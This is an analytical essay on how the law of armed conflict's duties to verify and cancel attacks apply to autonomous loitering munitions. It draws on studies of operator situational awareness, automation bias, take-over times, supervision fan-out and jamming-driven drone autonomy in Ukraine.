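In the other case, a pilot attacking a radar released a weapon, then noticed a church near the target and steered the weapon into some woods. The pilot was watching, recognised the church, and could still control the weapon. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the church might have been hit.

The duty also applies to people who only carry out a plan. Quéguiner imagines a tank driver who is ordered to fire on a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver cannot assume that the planners took them into account, and must at least pause to let them leave or ask for the order to be confirmed. An operator who sees passengers board the bus is in much the same position, except that the weapon will strike unless the operator acts.

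### To whom must it "become apparent"?

Article 57(2)(b) requires cancellation "if it becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful, but does not specify to whom. When states drafted the Protocol, Brazil proposed "if they perceive", and later recorded that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware. On that reading, the duty to cancel arises only when a person realises that the attack is unlawful, so it never arises if nobody is watching the target.

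A stricter reading of the rule on cancelling attacks would include what the operator should have noticed. The wording gives this limited support, because the rule has nothing similar to Article 41's protection of anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. But the stricter reading may not be needed, because the duty to verify targets already covers carelessness. An operator who ignored a working video feed may have failed to do everything feasible to check the target, even if it never became apparent that there was no lawful target.

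The weapon's software might also detect the change when no person does. Suppose the munition's camera detects people queuing at a bus stop and the software labels them as probable civilians, but the munition sends nothing back. Applying the word "apparent" to a label in a computer's memory would stretch its meaning. It is better to ask whether the people who planned the attack could feasibly have programmed the munition to break off when it produced such a label. If they could have but did not, they failed to take a precaution before launch.

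If the duty to cancel binds only people who know and can act, armies have an incentive to avoid it by buying weapons that give their operators no information and cannot be recalled. Remarks at a Sanremo roundtable, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), describe precautions as a continuous obligation that sometimes lasts into the execution of the attack and binds those with the authority and "practical capability" to take them. The United Kingdom made a similar declaration about the duty to cancel when it ratified the Protocol.

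Although attackers have a duty to cancel an attack in some circumstances, nothing in the Protocol requires them to stay able to do so with every weapon. Gunners cannot recall a shell, and some cruise missiles fly for more than an hour after launch, yet the law has never banned either for that reason. However, these weapons are normally aimed at a target or place that someone has already chosen. The attacker has to predict whether that target will still be lawful on impact, which is a narrower task than predicting everything a searching munition might find.

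A duty to stay able to cancel an attack is easier to defend if it applies only when circumstances could foreseeably change during the attack and the means of intervening are feasible. Two arguments together support this conditional duty. On the ICRC's reading, the duty to choose less harmful means may already require a weapon that leaves time for human intervention. Quéguiner also holds that the opening paragraph of Article 57, on "constant care" to spare civilians, has legal force of its own and covers military operations more broadly than attacks. The conditional duty would cover the bus, since buses often change passengers, but would rarely require an abort link in a gun that engages a missile for a few seconds.

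### Before activation or after it?

The main dispute is how much of this work people must finish before they activate the weapon. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements, so it wants them to assess every possible strike beforehand. It therefore treats activation as the start of the attack, and compares this with the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which laying a mine triggers several rules that usually apply to attacks.

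The ICRC proposes limits to keep that assessment valid until the strike. The one that matters most here would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, so nobody could lawfully set such a weapon to look for the bus. The August 2026 working paper called for states to restore this restriction, which had appeared in earlier drafts of their text.

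Sari finds a logical gap in this position. If people must verify the specific target before activation, and there is no specific target before activation, nobody could ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully, which the ICRC does not claim. The ICRC could reply that if the category of target is narrow enough, knowing the category is as good as knowing the object. This is nearly true for missiles flying at a warship. It is less true for tanks, because the software has to classify what the sensors detect and may mistake a tractor for a tank. Even under the ICRC's restrictions, part of the verification happens after activation and without a person.

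Sari accepts this and asks which parts people can hand over. He compares two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition that hunts radars, and the SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. The operator of a SPICE-250 normally assigns each bomb a target before release, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several kinds of target by itself.

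| Part of verification | Radar hunter, modelled on the Harpy | Image matcher, modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon listens for radar emissions in its assigned area | The weapon searches for objects such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns |
| Assessing reliability | It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy radars | It compares each image with features learned from examples |
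| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People approve the categories before launch and set the certainty required |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms one emitter and dives at once | The weapon ranks the candidates, tracks one and confirms the match before striking |

The radar-hunting weapon has a simpler task because it recognises targets by their hostile radar emissions, the same feature that defines the target category people approved. According to the manufacturer, it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. But the signal carries no information about who is near the radar, so the weapon may identify a radar correctly and still hit one that the enemy has parked beside a block of flats.

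The image matcher uses visual features as a proxy for military character, so its reliability depends on how closely those features correspond to the legal criteria. It must also keep tracking the right object between detection and strike. Sari warns that if the weapon kept learning, it might change the category that people had approved.

Because proportionality and the other precautions depend on the actual target, Sari concludes that planners can comply with these rules in three ways after the weapon is activated. The weapon can send its information to a person who makes the judgement, though this is slower. Software can make the judgement, but Sari doubts that current AI is sophisticated enough to assess proportionality. Or planners can programme the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its military usefulness.

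These options are more useful for the bus case than dividing verification into parts. Both of Sari's configurations involve military hardware, and in both, people complete the legal characterisation before launch. In the bus case, that characterisation went out of date. A weapon could have gathered good images, matched them correctly and tracked the right vehicle, and still have killed the passengers. They would have survived only if a person had looked again or the weapon had been programmed to break off.

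Sari also makes delegation depend on whether the machine can verify targets well enough in the circumstances. This test is reasonable, but legal analysis cannot show that any particular weapon passes it.

Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring human judgement, and that autonomous systems may in future carry out that analysis as well as people or better. Sari agrees that the text does not reserve every step for a human, but reads the words "everything feasible" as requiring a person's involvement, other things being equal, if that person could feasibly check the target with more confidence than the machine. The law may not require this if human checking would slow the attack so much that its military advantage disappeared.

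The United States emphasises the quality of the person's judgement. At the GGE's March 2026 session, its delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani. The delegation argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that the amount needed varies with the weapon and the mission. The United Kingdom took a similar view when it ratified the Protocol, recording that commanders necessarily base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time.

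This standard is fair to people who must make decisions during a war because it does not judge them with hindsight. Its weakness is that the "relevant time" could mean either activation or the strike. At 9.10 the commander correctly believed, in good faith, that soldiers were on the bus. The standard protects the passengers at 9.50 only if good faith requires the commander to ask how long that belief will remain true. The commander can also easily remain honestly mistaken when the weapon sends back no information.

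Mako and Al-Thani worry that flexible human judgement can become a formality when operators face many targets. Their evidence comes from decision-support software, where a person still authorises each strike. An autonomous weapon removes that step, so the risk may well be greater.

### When is a mistaken strike a violation?

The passengers' deaths would not by themselves prove that anyone had broken the law, because an attacker can meet the duty to verify a target and still be wrong about it. One version of the ICRC's draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. The British delegation objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and states agreed instead to require attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets.

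Quéguiner agrees that there is no duty of result, but maintains that bombing on mere suspicion is always a violation. He criticises reported American strikes in Iraq in 2003 on buildings where intelligence had placed a senior figure, although the attackers had no firm knowledge of who was there. The intelligence included satellite phone traces, which locate the phone but not necessarily its owner.

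International tribunals have examined what the attacker had reason to believe. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeals chamber asked whether an attacker with the available information could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. In *Strugar*, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the trial judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. Guilt in a criminal trial also depends on intent, but these cases show why the records of an attack matter.

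Small changes in the facts can therefore turn the strike on the bus from a mistake into a violation:

- The commander watches the bus on live video and limits the search to three minutes. The soldiers get off out of sight, behind a building, moments before the strike. This is probably a lawful mistake, if no further check was feasible.
- The commander knows that the bus will soon return to service but lets the weapon search for an hour without supervision. The violation occurs at activation, because the commander could foresee an attack on civilians and did not take feasible steps to prevent it.
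- The operator sees civilian passengers board, has time to abort, and does nothing. This breaches the duty to cancel, and may amount to a deliberate attack on civilians.
- The video freezes and the operator assumes that nothing has changed. Here the answer depends on whether the operator could have noticed the fault, and whether suspending the attack until the picture returned was feasible.

Responsibility for the error may also lie with those who planned the attack or supplied the intelligence. Quéguiner notes that planners usually depend on intelligence from others and may not have seen the target. They are still responsible if they had reliable intelligence but decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith, while the intelligence services are responsible for supplying unreliable information. For an autonomous weapon, that information includes test results. If tests had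 shown that the target profile also fitted ordinary buses, a commander who knew this could hardly call a strike on a bus an unforeseeable malfunction.

The same reasoning applies to the road attack, where the operator's abort command took eight seconds and the dive took six. The operator recognised the families and tried to stop the attack, so they probably met the duty to cancel. Whether there was a violation depends on whether the people who chose the munition knew about the delay, whether they could foresee civilian traffic, and whether they had another weapon that would have left enough time.

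## Why do operators lose track of the situation?

In the road attack, the operator recognised the families, but the abort command was too slow. If nothing on the screen had seemed wrong, the operator would never have sent the command. Human-factors researchers often analyse this kind of failure with a model by Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Endsley divides situational understanding into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

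Suppose the operator of the loitering munition has a video feed and a map. Each level can fail while the operator's reasoning at the other two is sound:

- **Perception:** The video has frozen on an image of army trucks. The operator correctly takes them for military vehicles and correctly expects the munition to dive at them, but the vehicles now on the road are civilian.
- **Comprehension:** The operator sees the civilian trucks clearly and knows that the munition will strike the next match, but takes them for the convoy in the intelligence report.
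- **Projection:** The operator sees the trucks and realises that families are in them, but expects them to turn off before they reach the search area. They drive straight on.

A more reliable video link would help only with the frozen image. The operator would still need better information about the traffic to avoid mistaking families for soldiers, and could foresee the strike only by knowing where the trucks are heading and where the munition will search next.

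Researchers can measure this understanding by pausing a simulation and asking participants what is going on. Wasura (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, combined an objective measure with participants' own ratings. The participants used a tablet to guide a swarm of robots towards a target, marking hazards the swarm had no information about. Most experiments on military AI record only whether people follow the machine's advice. That is easier to score, but a person can reject bad advice by luck, without understanding the situation.

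### Watching instead of doing

People who do a task themselves keep their understanding of it up to date. A driver who finds the way through a town usually remembers more of the route than a passenger does. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and observed what people did when it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

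The experiment is more than thirty years old, and its participants chose routes rather than targets. But the explanation does not depend on poor software, and better software could make the problem worse by leaving the operator less to do.

One possible remedy is an intermediate level of automation, which might keep operators involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested this idea by dividing a simulated control task between person and computer in various ways. Weapon designers have mostly automated more of the task instead. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces a progression from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release, to satellite-guided bombs, for which the operator only had to enter coordinates. An operator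 who enters coordinates has at least thought about one place, while the operator of a munition that searches for its target may have thought only about a type of vehicle, and so has less to compare with what appears on the screen.

### Long watches and rare targets

Attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and tiredness makes this worse. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty US personnel who had trained to find threats on the seabed in sonar images. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four search sessions of up to three hours each, at 7.00, 18.00, 0.30 and 7.00 the next morning. In three sessions, software drew dashed circles around possible targets but, like the navy's own systems, missed some real ones and circled some harmless objects.

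With the software's help, the participants detected targets as accurately when tired as when fresh. But when they were tired, their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether a detection was correct or a false alarm, and they trusted the software less.

That loss of self-knowledge matters legally because the law on attack has rules for cases of doubt. A tired supervisor who still spots most of the trucks, but can no longer tell a firm identification from a guess, is less likely to pause when they should. Accuracy held steady, but it is unclear whether the software prevented a decline at night, because everyone did their one unaided session in the morning or early evening.

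Smith and colleagues also review earlier findings on visual search. People give up sooner when what they are looking for is rare, may stop after finding one instance, and may assume that the software has marked everything. For someone supervising an autonomous weapon, the rare event is a wrong match. After fifty correct matches, the operator has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### Following the machine's advice

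*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

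Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 25% peak to beginners' overconfidence. People also switched more in harder rounds and when they had done badly in practice. These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on advice more than bias.

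*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring the harm. Participants played drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked with an enemy symbol and some with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could reconsider their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but never told them whether they had been right.

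In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. A humanlike manner made little difference, since people still reversed 65.1% of the time when the disagreement appeared only in a text box.

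Those participants were civilians. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched in about 8% of rounds and civilians in about 18%.

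The cadets still responded to advice, and switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as thoroughly tested. That description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

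AI advice had no measurable effect in an Australian study. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 test of 81 trainee officers. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while playing the gunner of a remote weapon, covering comrades at a checkpoint 500 metres away. A stranger walked into view, and the gunner could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, such as "vehicle", and some labels were wrong.

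Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard the correct ones too. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. In one set of clips, the trainees made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle, so they sometimes shot someone who posed no threat.

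*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies of military personnel, included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli participants and used a replica of a real targeting aid (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants showed aversion to the machine's recommendations instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software.

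This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But a comparison of two sources only shows which one people prefer, and doesn't test whether they would notice an error in either. Participants may also be more careful in an experiment than at work. Press reports from Gaza described Israeli officers approving targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

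The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in how well people could check for themselves. The Australian trainee gunners could see the stranger's hands. Holbrook's civilian participants had only their memory of a brief glimpse, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer (49 on a scale of 100) than those who kept it (66). People seem to rely on the machine most when their own evidence is poor. An operator with a narrow video view of a distant road may therefore be more like Holbrook's participants than the Australian trainees.

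### From advice to autonomous weapons

All these experiments on advice concern decision-support systems, where an officer who distrusts a recommendation can withhold approval. Aversion to AI is a safeguard only when the system needs that approval. An autonomous weapon can attack without it, so an operator who distrusts the weapon but hesitates to intervene has the same effect as one who trusts it completely.

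For autonomous weapons, the more important error is failing to act because the machine has given no warning. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this, because their participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. The finding that cadets resist bad advice is therefore little evidence of whether they would notice without prompting that a munition was about to hit the wrong truck.

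Caution is also needed because the participants faced no enemy fire and killed nobody, and in most of the experiments they worked for minutes, not through a night. Many were civilians, and *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* cites a comparison in which soldiers were on average more trusting and cooperative than civilians. If this greater trust extended to machines, studies of civilians would understate soldiers' reliance on them, but the West Point results suggest the opposite. Cadets are also not experienced operators. Public data on people supervising real autonomous weapons are scarce, and secrecy affects even the simulations. Smith and colleagues, for example, could not publish how often their sonar software was right.

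### Hidden modes and unexplained matches

An operator has to keep track of what the weapon is doing as well as what is happening around it. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, list awareness of what the automation is doing as a separate problem. They include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they knew where they wanted to go but not which mode the autopilot was in.

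A loitering munition could cause the same confusion if its video looked much the same whether it was searching, following a vehicle or beginning to dive. An operator who thought it was still searching would see the families' trucks and feel no urgency. The display could prevent this by showing the munition's current mode, the object it was following and the point after which nobody could stop the attack.

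Even an operator who knows what the weapon is doing may not know why. The circles in the sonar experiment came without explanations, so users could judge them only from experience. A munition might likewise report that a truck is a 92% match for a target without showing whether the match depended on the truck's shape, its heat or its place in a column. The operator then cannot tell whether the software detected a real sign of a military truck or relied on a feature that civilian trucks share.

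Explanations can help, but they can also persuade people to trust a wrong answer. In the research Shereshevsky describes, participants were less willing to approve strikes based on AI than on human intelligence, but more detailed information removed the difference. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes this effect as more thoughtful evaluation, but it also meant less resistance to the AI, which is an improvement only when the AI is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Operators also need an explanation early enough to use it, which is difficult if the munition dives within seconds of finding a match.

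### Information that was old at activation

An attentive operator with a good display can still start from an outdated picture. Suppose the last surveillance image of the road was 40 minutes old when the operator activated the munition, and the munition then searches for an hour. By the end of the search, the choice of target profile and search area rests on an image 100 minutes old. Everyone may have perceived and understood that image correctly, but projection failed because nobody allowed for how much the traffic could change in that time.

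The commander in the bus example had the same problem. Even if a data link brings newer information, earlier information can still influence how the operator interprets it. An operator who expects a military convoy may mistake a line of family trucks for one.

Training operators to concentrate would do little about a picture that was out of date before they began to watch.

### When automation improves understanding

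Automation can also give people more time to think. An analyst who no longer has to search hours of images for vehicles can work out who is in the vehicles instead. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) reported on a four-day simulated combat exercise in which AI software helped operators make decisions about targets faster and with less mental effort, though such decisions are not necessarily better informed.

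Smith and colleagues review research that suggests when such help works. Software that only highlights places to look has improved attention and detection, even when it makes mistakes, because the person still has to judge what is there. The kind of mistake also matters. People in a luggage-screening experiment found more threats when the software's false alarms looked clearly different from real ones, perhaps because dismissing them kept people engaged. But frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the system, and obvious errors damage trust even if it handles difficult cases perfectly.

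An autonomous weapon does not fit this pattern well, since it both assesses the match and carries out the strike. It could come closer if its sensors also alerted the supervisor to anything that did not fit the plan, such as a sudden rise in traffic or people walking beside the vehicles. Removing the supervisor's routine work helps only if they can then pay more attention to the road, so an army would lose the benefit if it used the time saved to give each operator more munitions to supervise.

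### What training and interfaces have achieved

The West Point experiment is the most encouraging evidence on training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that it suggests training against automation bias could be effective. The cadets' attitudes fit this view, since more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing. Yet the cadets were also more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's uses.

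Still, the experiment did not test a training course. The cadets knew more about AI, took the test three years later than the civilians, and got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52%. They were still less prone to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, but West Point selects its students, which might also explain the difference. A stronger test would be to give the training to a random half of a class and compare the two halves.

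Experience with a particular system may also help. PsyPost reports a study of fighter pilots working with drone swarms, in which one unreliable drone could reduce their trust in the whole system. Experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. An operator watching several munitions would need the same skill, because distrusting them all after one fault is as unhelpful as trusting them all.

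Kahn and colleagues point to evidence that the most effective interface designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Holbrook and colleagues describe a test of such designs in which people planned healthy meals with an AI's help, and measures that made them think analytically reduced their excessive trust. In targeting, the interface could, for example, give operators time to deliberate before it shows its advice, or show the advice only when they ask for it.

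The pause alone may not help much. Holbrook's own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed theirs when the robot disagreed. They had unlimited time to look at the image, but it no longer showed the symbol that would have settled the question.

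## When does human intervention come too late?

Human intervention comes too late once the weapon can no longer break off the attack. After the weapon signals a match, the operator has to notice the signal, understand the scene, decide what to do and send a command, and the command has to take effect. The operator can fulfil the duty to cancel an unlawful attack only if all of this happens before that point.

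Suppose a munition signals a match 12 seconds before impact. For the last 3 seconds it is too low and too fast to steer away, so the operator has 9 seconds to abort.

| Step | Time it takes | Time since the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Understand the scene | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Decide | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Send the command and have it take effect | 1 second | 11 seconds |

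The last chance to abort passes at 9 seconds, while the operator is still deciding. The command takes effect at 11 seconds, one second before impact but two seconds too late. The operator is alert, has an abort button and reaches the right conclusion, but has no effective veto.

A better radio link would not solve this, because the operator would still need 10 seconds even if the link were instant. The operator could save the most time in understanding the match. Someone who had already been watching the trucks might need one second for this instead of five, and would then finish with two seconds to spare. An earlier signal would also help, but the target would be further away and look smaller and less clear on camera, which could lengthen the second step.

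The operator's 12 seconds are partly a design choice, because a loitering munition can usually circle for another half minute before it dives. But waiting gives the target time to drive off and the enemy time to shoot the munition down.

The outcome also depends on what the weapon does when the operator runs out of time. If it needed approval to fire, instead of firing unless vetoed, the same slow operator would lose a target and the families on the road would live.

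### What driving experiments show

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control of automated cars, with 4,556 participants in total. Timing started when the car asked the driver to take over, or when a hazard appeared, and ended when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

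If that figure replaced the first three steps in the example, the operator would need less than four seconds and would seem to have ample time to veto. But the driving task is easier in some important ways. A driver can brake before fully understanding the hazard, and braking is often a reasonable first response. An operator who aborted every match by reflex would make the weapon useless, so they have to work out whether each match is wrong. A request to take over also tells the driver that they need to act, whereas most match signals may be correct and require no action.

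The measurement stops at the driver's first action, good or bad. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. A weapon operator under the same pressure might save time by skipping the check that the veto is meant to allow.

If operators take 8 seconds on average to respond and have 9, many of them may still be late. In the driving studies, conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). The averages exclude people who never reacted, so the true figures are worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show how much time would be safe. They describe two earlier reviews that suggest figures. According to one, less than 7 seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds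 seems adequate.

The direction of some effects probably carries over to weapons better than the number of seconds does. Comparisons within the same studies showed that:

- Drivers were about 1.0 second faster the second time they had to take over. An operator who rarely needs to veto a strike will usually be closer to the first-time condition.
- Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds. Operators may have a radio or tablet in their hands.
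- A sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual warning, though few studies tested this.

None of these savings alone would make up the two seconds missing in the example.

Drivers also took longer to take control when they were given more time. When a car counted down for 60 seconds, they took nearly 20 seconds on average, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. People may therefore be able to act sooner than a slow average suggests. Weapon testers would need to give operators realistic deadlines, because timing operators who feel no urgency would overstate the delay. They would also need to count how many operators stop the right strikes in time, because timing only button presses would understate it.

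### How many weapons can one person supervise?

An operator with several munitions may be looking at the wrong one when the clocks start. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can manage with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed an equation for the number of robots one person can operate. Its usual form is:

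fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each weapon can work alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention (its interaction time), one operator can manage five weapons. While the first works alone, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

That schedule keeps the operator busy for all 75 seconds of every cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four weapons would keep this operator busy for 80% of the cycle and three for 60%, so a 70% limit would cut the number of weapons from five to three.

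Cummings and Mitchell also changed the formula to include the time that machines spend waiting for a person:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)) + 1

A weapon may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not realised that it needs attention. In the example, if lost situational understanding adds 15 seconds of waiting, one operator can manage three weapons (60 ÷ 30 + 1). If it adds 45 seconds, the operator can manage only two.

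In an experiment to measure these waits, 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and the other with 13. Each had one of four levels of computer support. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

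Waits caused by lost situational understanding averaged 263.7 seconds, compared with 35.0 seconds for waits in queues. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions. The reduction was 36% even when the computer did the arming and firing, so a veto window nearly three times as long as the required 11 seconds did not eliminate the problem.

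More help from the software could also make things worse. One version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Participants became fixated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and then faced several problems at once. An army that gives operators a tool for managing their workload should test whether they still watch the targets.

The experiment had only three people at each level of support. Everyone supervised four drones, so the percentages come from the formula, not from observing people supervise five or six. The researchers also counted operators as unaware if they did nothing when a drone had a problem, though some may have been thinking. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the experiment gives good reason to count the time before an operator notices a problem.

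In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, and found that both overestimated it. Their own model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The wider the gap between the two, the further the team falls short of its potential. For example, the operator of a munition over a road might expect nothing to change for a minute when the traffic can change in 20 seconds.

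*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, found in its mathematical analysis and simulations that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. However, the simulated robots were surveying an area, so waiting for an operator's attention only made them finish later. If a munition will strike unless an operator vetoes it, a similar delay can mean that the veto comes after the strike.

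For this reason, even the corrected formula overestimates how many munitions one operator can supervise when the operator's main job is to stop bad strikes. With five munitions and 15 seconds for each, the operator watches each one a fifth of the time. If a second munition signals a match just as the operator turns to the first, the operator won't get to it for 15 seconds, and the 9 seconds available to stop its strike will have passed. The formula also wrongly treats munitions over the same road as independent. When families leave the town together, all five may signal matches within moments of each other.

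### When the link is jammed

If the enemy jams the radio link, a command may never reach the weapon, however quickly the operator decides. An operator who loses only the video can still abort the attack as a precaution, but one who can no longer send commands cannot intervene, even if the video still works.

Jamming has led armies in Ukraine to automate the last stage of drone flight. An operator must steer a remotely piloted drone until it hits, but the signal is often weakest or most heavily jammed near the target. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) concluded that electronic warfare and fast-changing fighting had made traditional drone systems insufficient. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes one response, Ukrainian software that developers can add to various drones for navigation, target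 recognition and the final approach.

Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on that study, said that drones fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres autonomously. At 100 kilometres an hour, this takes about 4 to 36 seconds. If the link fails at the handover, the operator last sees the target that long before impact, and nobody can act on anything that happens in between.

AI guidance was still rare in early 2025. Breaking Defense reported that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used it. By 2026, the newsletter Trench Art described widespread adoption and called the jamming problem largely solved, because software could steer a drone to its target after the operator lost contact. In October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using one company's autonomous drone and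 that Russia was also deploying AI-enabled drones.

Most of these weapons still depend on people for much of the attack. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI in Ukraine as still mainly "human-in-the-loop". Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, found that pilots flew the drones by hand until the last part of the attack. Valle also doubted that armies would want full autonomy even if it were technically possible. A drone that only follows a vehicle the pilot has chosen is not an autonomous weapon, but intervention can still come too late if the pilot chose the wrong vehicle and notices the mistake only after losing the link to the drone.

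Some drones rely more on software. The Bumblebee, made by a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Its software helps it pick out a target from a stored library, lock on and steer to impact. Long-range drones compare roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images to navigate without GPS, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Near the target, the ministry says, they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control, and the software analyses live video to identify military equipment. If the software also chooses which vehicle to hit at that point, it is selecting the target as well as guiding the drone.

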